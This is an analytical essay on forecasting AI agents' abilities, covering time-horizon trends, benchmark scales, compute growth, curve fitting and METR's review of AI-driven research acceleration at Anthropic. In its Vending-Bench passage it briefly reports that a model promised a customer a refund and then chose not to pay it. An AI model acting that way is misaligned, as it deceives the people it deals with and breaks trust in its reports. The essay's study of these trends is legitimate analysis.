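Research at an AI company is still an unusual kind of work. Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, order stock and set prices. Its score is the money it has at the end.

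| Model | Released | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | $574 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | $3,839 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |

In eight months, models went from roughly breaking even to making a substantial profit, although Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The work is messy and each run is long, so the improvement is evidence for a trend in agency. But the simulator calculates the balance automatically, and a developer could train models on similar simulations. A high balance also doesn't prove good management. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it.

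The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, comes closer to paid work. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and product design. The median project had taken a professional about 11.5 hours. Human graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%.

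With GPT-5's horizon of 2.3 hours and β = 1, METR's curve predicts success on about 17% of tasks lasting 11.5 hours, but the model's actual score was 1.7%. At that task length, this score corresponds to a horizon of about 12 minutes, a twelfth of METR's figure. The estimate is crude because the projects varied greatly in length and many needed skills with images and design software that METR doesn't test. The scores are also more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

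### A constant lag or slower growth

If the horizon for messy work is always shorter than METR's by the same factor, the forecast changes little, because reaching a given horizon takes only a few more doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 12 means a delay of 13 months, and Naam's factor of 41 means a delay of about 19 months.

Slower growth matters much more. Agents need a little over six doublings to get from OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2.2 hours in October 2026 to tasks that take a person a month. That would take nearly two years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about two years and seven months if it doubles every five. If the work requires 80% success and the 80% horizon really doubles only every 19 months, it would take more than 14 years.

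*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan in November 2026, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

The gap between checkable and messy work can grow in hours even if messy work stays the same number of months behind. Suppose agents can do ten-hour tasks when the work is easy to check and one-hour tasks when it isn't. After both horizons grow tenfold, they are 100 hours and 10 hours. The gap has grown from 9 hours to 90, but messy work is no further behind in time. The ratio between the horizons could also increase if progress on checkable work sped up while progress on messy work continued at its old pace.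 Greenblatt thinks this has begun. On his large software projects, each doubling is easier than the last for agents that can find and repair their own mistakes. In that case, METR's trend would be a poor guide to messy work, but a forecaster could still extrapolate a trend measured on messy work itself.

At 50% success, the data suggest that agents' performance on messy work lags behind their performance on tidy work but improves at a similar rate. Agents improved at a similar rate on METR's messier and tidier tasks, and their performance on computer-use tasks kept improving quickly from a much lower starting point. The horizon calculated from OpenAI's data doubled about every five months, which is within METR's interval of 3.5 to 5.3 months for models released since 2023. The ratio of METR's best horizon to OpenAI's internal one was also similar in the autumn (12) and in March 2026 (roughly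 14). However, the two ratios use different sets of METR tasks, and OpenAI's staff may have changed what they delegated, so a moderate difference in growth rates could easily have gone unnoticed.

At 80% success, the evidence suggests slower growth, but a fixed share of impossible tasks would produce the same pattern. OpenAI could determine which explanation is right by having its own researchers attempt a random sample of the tasks its agents failed.

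Slower growth is most plausible for judgement, which is also where the data are poorest. Greenblatt believes judgement is improving slowly even though he expects rapid progress overall, and METR's researchers found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. But one person's impression and a single set of results aren't enough to estimate how fast judgement is improving. Erdil's claim that there is no clear trend to extrapolate is still true of judgement, though no longer of the tasks of a few hours that researchers give to agents.

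## Whether agency and common sense rise with general ability

A forecaster who has no trend for agency or common sense could try using the trend in general ability instead. Models that get better at mathematics usually get better at programming, science questions and games too. If one underlying ability produces most of these gains, forecasters can use its trend to predict agency and common sense. But if developers have to improve each ability separately, models could keep getting better at mathematics for years while their agency barely changed, and forecasts based on general ability would be much too early.

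### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses models that have taken more than one benchmark to estimate how much harder one benchmark is than another. If an old model took only benchmark A and a new one took only benchmark B, they can be compared through a third model that took both.

Their formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

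score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. GPT-4's estimated ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula gives 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

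The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, the test about pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They then fitted the other values to 1,324 published scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including common-sense tests such as HellaSwag, PIQA and SimpleBench, and agency tests such as OSWorld. The calculation ignores release dates, so the method doesn't force ability to rise steadily.

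Even so, the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The average hides a change of pace, from 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 afterwards. Ho and colleagues also found a close relation (an R² of 0.85) between ability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. With the horizon h in minutes, it is

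h = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

If ability grows by g units a year, the horizon doubles every ln 2 / (3.69g) years. At 0.55 units a year, the doubling time is about 4 months. The paper's main text gives about 5 months, which corresponds to the lower end of the interval for growth.

Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Capabilities Index (ECI), which Naam compared with company data. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but Lewis objects that equal steps on this scale aren't necessarily equal steps in ability. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, gaining 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every 4.3 months.

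Epoch AI fitted this trend to models released up to June 2026. For mid-November it predicted a score of 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. *The Epoch Brief* then reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, the top of that interval (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Some of the difference from the predicted 168 may come from revisions, because Epoch AI re-estimates every model's score as new results arrive. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, had 164 points when Lee wrote *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 166 in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

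### How much one factor explains

A single scale describes each model with one number. Principal component analysis tests how accurate that description is. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of the remaining variation. If ten tests measured ten unrelated things, each component would account for roughly a tenth of the variation.

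Real benchmark scores are far more closely correlated than that. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half the variation in scores on benchmarks created since 2023 to one component. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variation across five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and he cites a larger study by Ilić and Gignac that found 66%. In tests of human intelligence, one component usually explains between 40% and 60%.

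| Analysis | Models | Tests | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% | |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | From 2023 or later | About half | Not published |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% | 7% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% | 6% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% | About 10% |
| Krakauer, since September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% | 35% |

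Other researchers have found more than one factor. Burnell and colleagues reported three in 2023, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, such findings conflict when the tests don't cover enough of the relevant abilities.

Epoch AI's second component gives positive weights to simulated office work (0.42) and to two tests of operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35). It gives negative weights to questions about videos (−0.35), a visual test of intuitive physics (−0.28) and the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark (−0.26). Older Claude models scored highest on this component and GPT-5 lowest, hence its name, "Claudiness". So two models with the same general ability could differ in agency, and the more agentic one would tend to be worse at mathematics and vision. But the component was barely larger than random data would be expected to produce.

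Common sense, as SimpleBench measures it, is closely associated with the main component. SimpleBench has a weight of 0.27, compared with the highest weight of 0.30 for GPQA. Among the tests of agency, Balrog, a set of games, also has a weight of 0.27, but the office and computer-use tests are not among the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights. These weights are rough because Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of the five most similar models.

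Epoch AI's analysis doesn't include the older common-sense tests. Krakauer found that WinoGrande and HellaSwag scores correlated positively with scores on six other benchmarks, though the weakest of his 28 correlations was between WinoGrande and a mathematics test (0.42, against an average of 0.82). He left both tests out when he calculated the components. All of these tests ask explicit questions, so they can't show whether the unprompted use of common sense follows the main component.

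Much of the agreement between tests may reflect when developers released the models. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 2 to 16 because both increase with age. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields, almost as high as the 0.79 within a field, and warned that comparing models from widely separated years raises such correlations. Dividing models by period, as Krakauer did, reduces the problem. The first component's share then falls to 64% in the latest period, when developers had begun training models to reason at length. But that figure comes from only four models, which can produce at most three components, so even unrelated scores would give the first component at least a third.

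### Moravec's paradox and the chess comparison

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is an older reason to expect agency to lag behind mathematics. It is the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse. Moravec argued that perception and movement had improved through hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while abstract reasoning had had little time to improve. Human walking is therefore much harder for a programmer to match than human arithmetic.

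In his version, which he explained to Barnett in their podcast, Erdil looks at how much people differ, which at chess is enormously. A club player rated 1200 could expect to score about one point in 10,000 games against a world champion rated 2800. Erdil estimated that chess programs needed about 100,000 times as much computing power to climb from 1200 to 2800. Yet the two players' brains are similar in size and use similar amounts of energy, so the club player must be using his brain very inefficiently.

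If evolution had optimised people for chess, they couldn't differ so much in their ability to play it. Nobody needs 100,000 times as much food as anyone else, because evolution has optimised how bodies use energy. Erdil inferred that when people differ little in an ability, evolution has probably been optimising it for a long time, and it will be harder for AI to reach human level. Barnett's example was assembling flat-pack furniture, which most people can do but few do brilliantly. Erdil put agency and common sense in the same category. He presented the relationship between human variation and difficulty for AI as a tendency, and accepted that it had counterexamples.

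Language is an important counterexample to Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox. Nearly every adult can hold a conversation, but very few can do research mathematics, so this version predicts that AI would master mathematics first. By Barnett's count of domains, language came first. Moravec's own version fits this order better, since language is recent in evolutionary terms. It still predicts slow progress in agency, because animals have had to pursue goals in changing surroundings for as long as they have had brains.

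The availability of training data explains the same order without reference to evolution. Developers had vast amounts of text from which models could learn language, and programs could check answers in mathematics, but developers had very few records of people carrying out plans. This explanation implies that agency will improve quickly once developers produce that data, whereas an evolutionary obstacle might remain.

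Erdil's premise about agency is also hard to test. Researchers can express differences in chess skill as computing power because chess programs exist at every level of play, but they have no such range of programs for the ability to see a project through. People may also differ in this ability more than he assumes, since most adults can run an errand but far fewer can run a company.

The choice of examples may also exaggerate the paradox. People bring it up when a task is easy for them and hard for machines, or the other way round. They rarely mention tasks that are easy for both, such as alphabetising a list, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Establishing a general tendency would require sampling tasks of all four kinds without knowing in advance how hard each one is for people or machines. Epoch AI suspects a similar bias in benchmarks, where the tests that leading models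 fail attract the most attention.

Recent results support the paradox less than those of early 2025 did. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model that almost solved ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted set-up also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. FrontierMath is a test for expert mathematicians, while ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be easy for anyone, although people often fail it.

Physical skill would be a better test. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics benchmark, and no other model in the comparison scored above 39.4%. That is a large gain in the area where Moravec's argument ought to be strongest. But a simulation leaves out much of what makes handling real objects difficult, and Anthropic gave no human score.

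Where the human range on a task is narrow, AI that reaches the level of the weakest people is already close to passing the best. It may spend years below the human range and then cross it within a single generation of models. This favours neither forecast, but slow progress in agency up to 2025 would then be weak evidence of how long AI will take to pass the best people.

### What Barnett and Erdil expected from transfer

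Barnett traced much of his disagreement with Erdil to transfer learning. He doubted that recordings of people at work would be enough to train an agent from scratch. They might produce a system that could do only one narrow thing well, like those that learned to play the computer game StarCraft. But a model that already knew a great deal about the world might need only enough recordings to get started. Developers could then let it attempt tasks and train it on the successful attempts.

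Erdil agreed that this was the most promising approach. He thought it more than 80% likely that a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) showing models making and following plans could give the models of early 2025 the agency they lacked. But nobody had the data or knew what it would cost to produce. So Erdil and Barnett disagreed more about how much it would cost to train AI to have agency than about whether AI could learn it, and that cost depends on how well training transfers.

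Erdil also saw signs that transfer was weak. Models had learned to combine known results into proofs, but he had never seen one propose an original definition that a mathematician found interesting. Barnett acknowledged such limitations but put more weight on how far models had already exceeded his expectations. Before language models, he hadn't expected training on text to produce systems that could follow his points in long, complex conversations unlike anything in their training data.

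Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The ECI could keep rising in both, but in a contingent world any ability that developers neglected would fall behind the index.

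### What later models show

Later models specialise, but not by much compared with how fast they all improve. Lee calculated separate index scores for different fields. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. At 14 points a year, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores equals about five months of progress. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar profile. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), it came first overall on a set of professional tasks despite doing badly at software engineering.

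WeirdML V2, the test on which progress didn't speed up, is better evidence about whether gains transfer to tasks that models weren't trained for. Models get only five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch AI suggested that progress hadn't accelerated because developers hadn't trained models for such conditions. That fits a world in which progress depends on what developers choose to train for, although the record is short.

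Results on games, however, suggest that agency does rise with general ability. Few developers are likely to have trained models on Earthborne Rangers, yet leading models now outscore the median person at it, so general ability has evidently carried over to an unfamiliar task that requires planning. But if developers trained the models on hundreds of other games, the improvement may only reflect transfer from one game to another, which is much narrower than the transfer Barnett's argument requires.

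Paid work matters more for the forecast. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. In November, Hong (2026) added newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the ECI.

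But performance at paid work has risen along with the ECI. On the Remote Labor Index, the set of freelance projects, GPT-5 completed 1.7% acceptably in 2025. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%. The odds of an acceptable result rose about fortyfold while the ECI rose from 150 to 174. If the log-odds rise linearly with the ECI, a model at 166, the score of several leading models in October, should complete about 17% of the projects. The other models in Anthropic's comparison completed between 17.9% and 21.3%.

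Extending the same line gives 90% at an ECI of about 190, which the best models would reach around the start of 2028 if they gained 14 points a year. A trend in general ability could be used in this way to forecast agency when there is no trend in agency to extend. However, the line depends mainly on two points, and developers had a year after the benchmark's release to train models on similar projects. If that training produced most of the gain, the forecast will hold only while developers continue it, and only for the kinds of work they choose.

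## What drives the trend and which curve to extend

A trend line supports a forecast only while the causes of the trend continue. If a child is 110 centimetres tall at five and grows six centimetres a year, a straight line predicts a height of 2.9 metres at 35. The forecast is wrong, even with accurate measurements, because children stop growing in their teens. Extending the trend in time horizons likewise assumes that the causes of their growth will last or that others will replace them.

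### Computing power, algorithms and longer runs

Developers improve agents in four main ways. They use more computing power in training, find algorithms that use that power more efficiently, give models more reinforcement learning on the kinds of tasks agents do, and let the finished model spend longer on each task.

Training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year. Erdil estimates that developers could increase it a little more than a thousandfold by 2030, which implies about the same pace, since five years of fourfold growth comes to 1,024. Effective compute, which counts an algorithm that halves the computing power needed as a doubling of compute, has grown roughly tenfold a year. Better algorithms have therefore contributed about threefold a year, roughly as much as the growth in training compute.

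Compute can keep growing only while someone pays for it. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from combining companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company grows faster than before. Revenue can pay for more compute for now, but sustaining the same pace of compute growth after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

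Before 2024, time horizons grew about threefold a year, roughly as fast as training compute. They have since grown about tenfold a year without a matching jump in compute, so something else must have contributed. The obvious candidates are reinforcement learning and longer runs, but Epoch AI notes that developers adopted both, along with models that write out their reasoning, within the same few months. We therefore can't tell from the data how much each contributed.

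Reinforcement learning and longer runs have different limits. A developer pays for reinforcement learning once, during training, but someone has to pay for a longer run every time an agent does a task. METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, so a 27-hour task represents $1,350 to $2,700 of human work. A developer can lengthen the horizon by letting the agent spend up to that amount, but beyond it, hiring a person is cheaper.

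A cause of the trend can also speed up without changing the trend much. In spring 2026, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that he expected a substantial increase in training compute that year, mostly in pretraining, and large returns from it. OpenAI's later figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, broke from their earlier trend. But Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ECI and a second index, MCI, did not. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how much they gain from producing many tokens. A model might then get better at predicting the next token without improving as much at long chains of reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

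### The slowdown that hasn't come

The argument from early 2026 that growth would soon slow was about how much compute reinforcement learning uses. If reinforcement learning takes up a share s of a model's training compute, using ten times as much of it multiplies the model's total training compute by 1 + 9s.

| Share of training compute before | Total after a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning |
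|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01 times as much |
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 5.5 times |

Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million, which nobody can afford. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute, it can grow only about as fast as compute as a whole, and the doubling time should return towards seven months.

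The forecast hadn't come true by November 2026, though it allowed until 2027. The arithmetic about cost is sound, but it leaves out other ways to maintain the pace of progress. Developers can get more from each unit of reinforcement learning, improve pretraining, or use AI to speed up their own research.

Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven adds about 3.4 doublings. That makes the horizon roughly ten times as long as the old trend predicts, which puts it two years ahead. It would keep that lead even if growth then returned to the old rate.

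### Formulas for three kinds of growth

Let H₀ be the current horizon and d the number of months the next doubling takes. If every later doubling also takes d months, the horizon after t months is H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d). A forecaster should expect this curve if the causes of growth keep increasing by the same percentage each year and their effects on the horizon don't change.

If instead each doubling takes only a fraction r of the time the last one took, growth is superexponential. The first n doublings take

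t = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

If the first doubling takes d = 3.6 months and each later one takes r = 0.9 times as long as the one before, successive doublings take 3.6, 3.2 and 2.9 months, and so on. Their total approaches d/(1 − r) = 36 months, so on this curve the horizon becomes infinite in three years.

Growth that levels off at a ceiling K follows an S-shaped curve,

H(t) = K / (1 + (K/H₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d)).

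Far below the ceiling, this curve is almost the same as constant doubling. If the horizon is 27 hours and the ceiling is 1,000 hours, the doubling time is now about 3.7 months instead of 3.6. METR's measurements are much too imprecise to detect that difference, so the absence of a visible slowdown is weak evidence against a ceiling at 1,000 hours.

### An agent that repairs its mistakes

The argument for superexponential growth starts from how agents fail at long tasks. If an agent makes one mistake per hour's worth of human work, repairs a share c of its mistakes, and fails the task whenever a mistake goes unrepaired, then its risk of failure is a constant 1 − c per hour and its 50% horizon is ln 2 / (1 − c) hours.

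| Mistakes repaired | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 hours |
| 95% | 14 hours |
| 99% | 69 hours |
| 99.5% | 139 hours |
| 100% | No limit |

An agent that repairs every mistake can complete tasks of any length. Raising the repair rate from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon, but so does raising it from 99% to 99.5%, a gain one-tenth as large. If the repair rate rises by the same number of percentage points each year, the horizon doubles faster and faster.

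But developers might instead halve the share of unrepaired mistakes at regular intervals, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. The horizon would then double at regular intervals too, which is ordinary exponential growth. The argument shows that superexponential growth is possible, but showing that it is likely would require measurements of repair rates over time.

The best-known forecast to use such a curve is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Their timeline model allowed for each doubling to take less time than the last. They have also argued that if AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point, which an exponential never does.

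One objection is that AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to outperform everyone. Chess programs beat every grandmaster, but that doesn't mean they can solve problems of unlimited length, as measured by how long a grandmaster would take. A forty-year career contains about 80,000 working hours. Reaching that from 27 hours takes 11.5 doublings, or about three and a half years at 3.6 months per doubling, even without superexponential growth.

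The more serious objection is that the date the formula gives depends largely on how quickly doubling times are assumed to shrink, which a forecaster can choose without measuring. With d = 3.6 months and r = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months whether it starts at 27 hours or at one minute. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 72 months.

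The AI Futures Project's revisions show how much such choices matter. Its December 2025 update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, reports that improvements to the model since AI 2027 made its forecast dates roughly three to five years later. The main reason was that the forecasters had become more cautious about how much AI would speed up research before being able to automate it.

### From 27 hours to a work year

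A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. METR's highest horizon is 27 hours, so reaching 2,000 takes log₂(2,000/27) = 6.2 doublings. The table starts from November 2026 and gives the result for several curves.

| Curve | Time to 2,000 hours | Date | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 3.6 months | 22 months | September 2028 | 270 hours |
| Each doubling takes 7 months | 43 months | June 2030 | 90 hours |
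| 3.6 months, then 10% less each time | 17 months | April 2028 | 390 hours |
| 3.6 months, then 10% more each time | 29 months | April 2029 | 220 hours |
| 3.6 months at first, ceiling of 4,000 hours | 26 months | January 2029 | 260 hours |
| 3.6 months at first, ceiling of 1,000 hours | Never | | 220 hours |

Over this distance, the doubling time matters more than the shape of the curve. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven adds 21 months to the forecast, whereas making each doubling 10% shorter than the one before takes off only five. The shape matters more if the curve levels off below the target, because the trend then never reaches it.

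The last column shows that the curves will be hard to tell apart. A year from now, every curve that starts at 3.6 months gives a horizon between 220 and 390 hours. That is less than a twofold range, while METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone spanned more than fourfold. One new result could probably rule out the seven-month curve but not distinguish between the others.

An error in the starting point shifts every date. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated would shift them by about four months at the faster rate. The projection is also for tasks like METR's and a 50% chance of success, so reaching 2,000 hours wouldn't mean that AI could replace an employee for a year.

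### Several curves through the same points

Past data don't determine which curve to extend. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* compares a straight line through the logarithms of METR's horizons with a line that bends once, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The bent line scores better, which is evidence against one constant doubling time since 2019, but a curve that bends gradually might score as well.

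Epoch AI compared eight curves, including a straight line, a pair of lines, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola. It fitted each to early data, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. This resembles real forecasting more closely than Moss's test, which mostly filled gaps between known points. For the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics, the pair of lines did best, with one line for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But for each measure, several curves that keep accelerating did about equally well.

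A simple calculation shows why. Each of the curves below passes through 27 hours in November 2026. The first doubles every 7.6 months before 2024 and every 4.3 months from then on. The others have no break, and their next doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Model | Measured on version 1.1 | Break in 2024 | Doublings 5% shorter each time | Doublings 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.5–3 seconds (estimate) | 1.9 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 22 seconds |
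| GPT-4 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) | 2.7 min | 2.6 min | 8.5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min (32–106) | 55 min | 51 min | 79 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 h (2.8–12.2) | 3.9 h | 3.4 h | 4.1 h |

The curve with a break and the curve with 5% shrinkage both fall within every range, and they differ by less than half at every point. But their forecasts diverge. Starting from 27 hours, the curve with a break reaches a work year after 27 months, and the 5% curve after 20. After six years, the 5% curve gives an infinite horizon, while the curve with a break is still doubling every 4.3 months. The curve with 10% shrinkage fits the last two models but puts GPT-2 and GPT-4 too high. This is only weak evidence against it, because GPT-2's figure comes from tasks that hardly test agency and the 27 hours come from a different set of tasks.

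Lewis points out that the steady rise of the ECI and the exponential rise of the time horizon are the same trend plotted on different vertical axes.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

We can't tell from the past record which curve to extend, so evidence about the causes matters more. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

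METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

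The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that AECI's slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, to explain the difference.

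Unreleased models contributed to the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7, and that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. The internal models make that interpretation harder to defend. But in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data well.

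Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can check the benchmark calculation in outline, but they therefore have to take METR's overall judgement largely on trust.

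Anthropic's own estimates were already close to that figure. In its public risk report that August, the company described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

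### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it thought other factors had probably contributed late in 2025. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, some staff put the speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR gave those estimates little weight because the staff hadn't thought much about their answers. AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own.

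A rival explanation for the acceleration doesn't involve AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist breaks the ECI down by company. The industry's best scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. The slope for Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, at a different time, and Anthropic may simply have sped up because it began large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to provide much.

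This explanation is hard to dismiss on the public evidence, and it would also account for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. METR accepts part of the explanation for late 2025. The material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI has since become the main cause.

The two explanations support different curves. If Anthropic only caught up, its progress should continue at the new, faster rate, and a forecaster can extend a straight line on the ECI. If AI is speeding up its own development, the rate should keep rising.

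### Why feedback would make the projections too slow

Simple extrapolation assumes that progress doesn't affect its own pace. With feedback, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last requires each doubling to make later progress about 11% faster (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11).

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the rate of overall progress also implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the two normally contribute equally to progress and compute growth doesn't speed up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

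Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so making two to three times as many discoveries with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her rough estimate to ten times as much labour because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her calculation starts from METR's figure, so it can't confirm it, and her estimate would be lower if Anthropic had merely caught up.

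Running out of easy ideas is also the main force that could stop the feedback. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs it against the effect of better AI doing more research. In a simple version, AI does all the research on a fixed supply of hardware. Let X be the total research effort so far and X^p the quality of the software. Better software does more research, so X grows at a rate proportional to X^p. If p is greater than 1, X becomes infinite in finite time. If p equals 1, growth is exponential, and if p is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

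The value of p is uncertain, and this version leaves out the possibility that experiments will become a bottleneck. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a twofold speed-up from labour alone already rules out the strictest view, in which research can go no faster than the supply of compute allows. He still finds it plausible that compute will become the limit later, and that some algorithms can be discovered only by training larger models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

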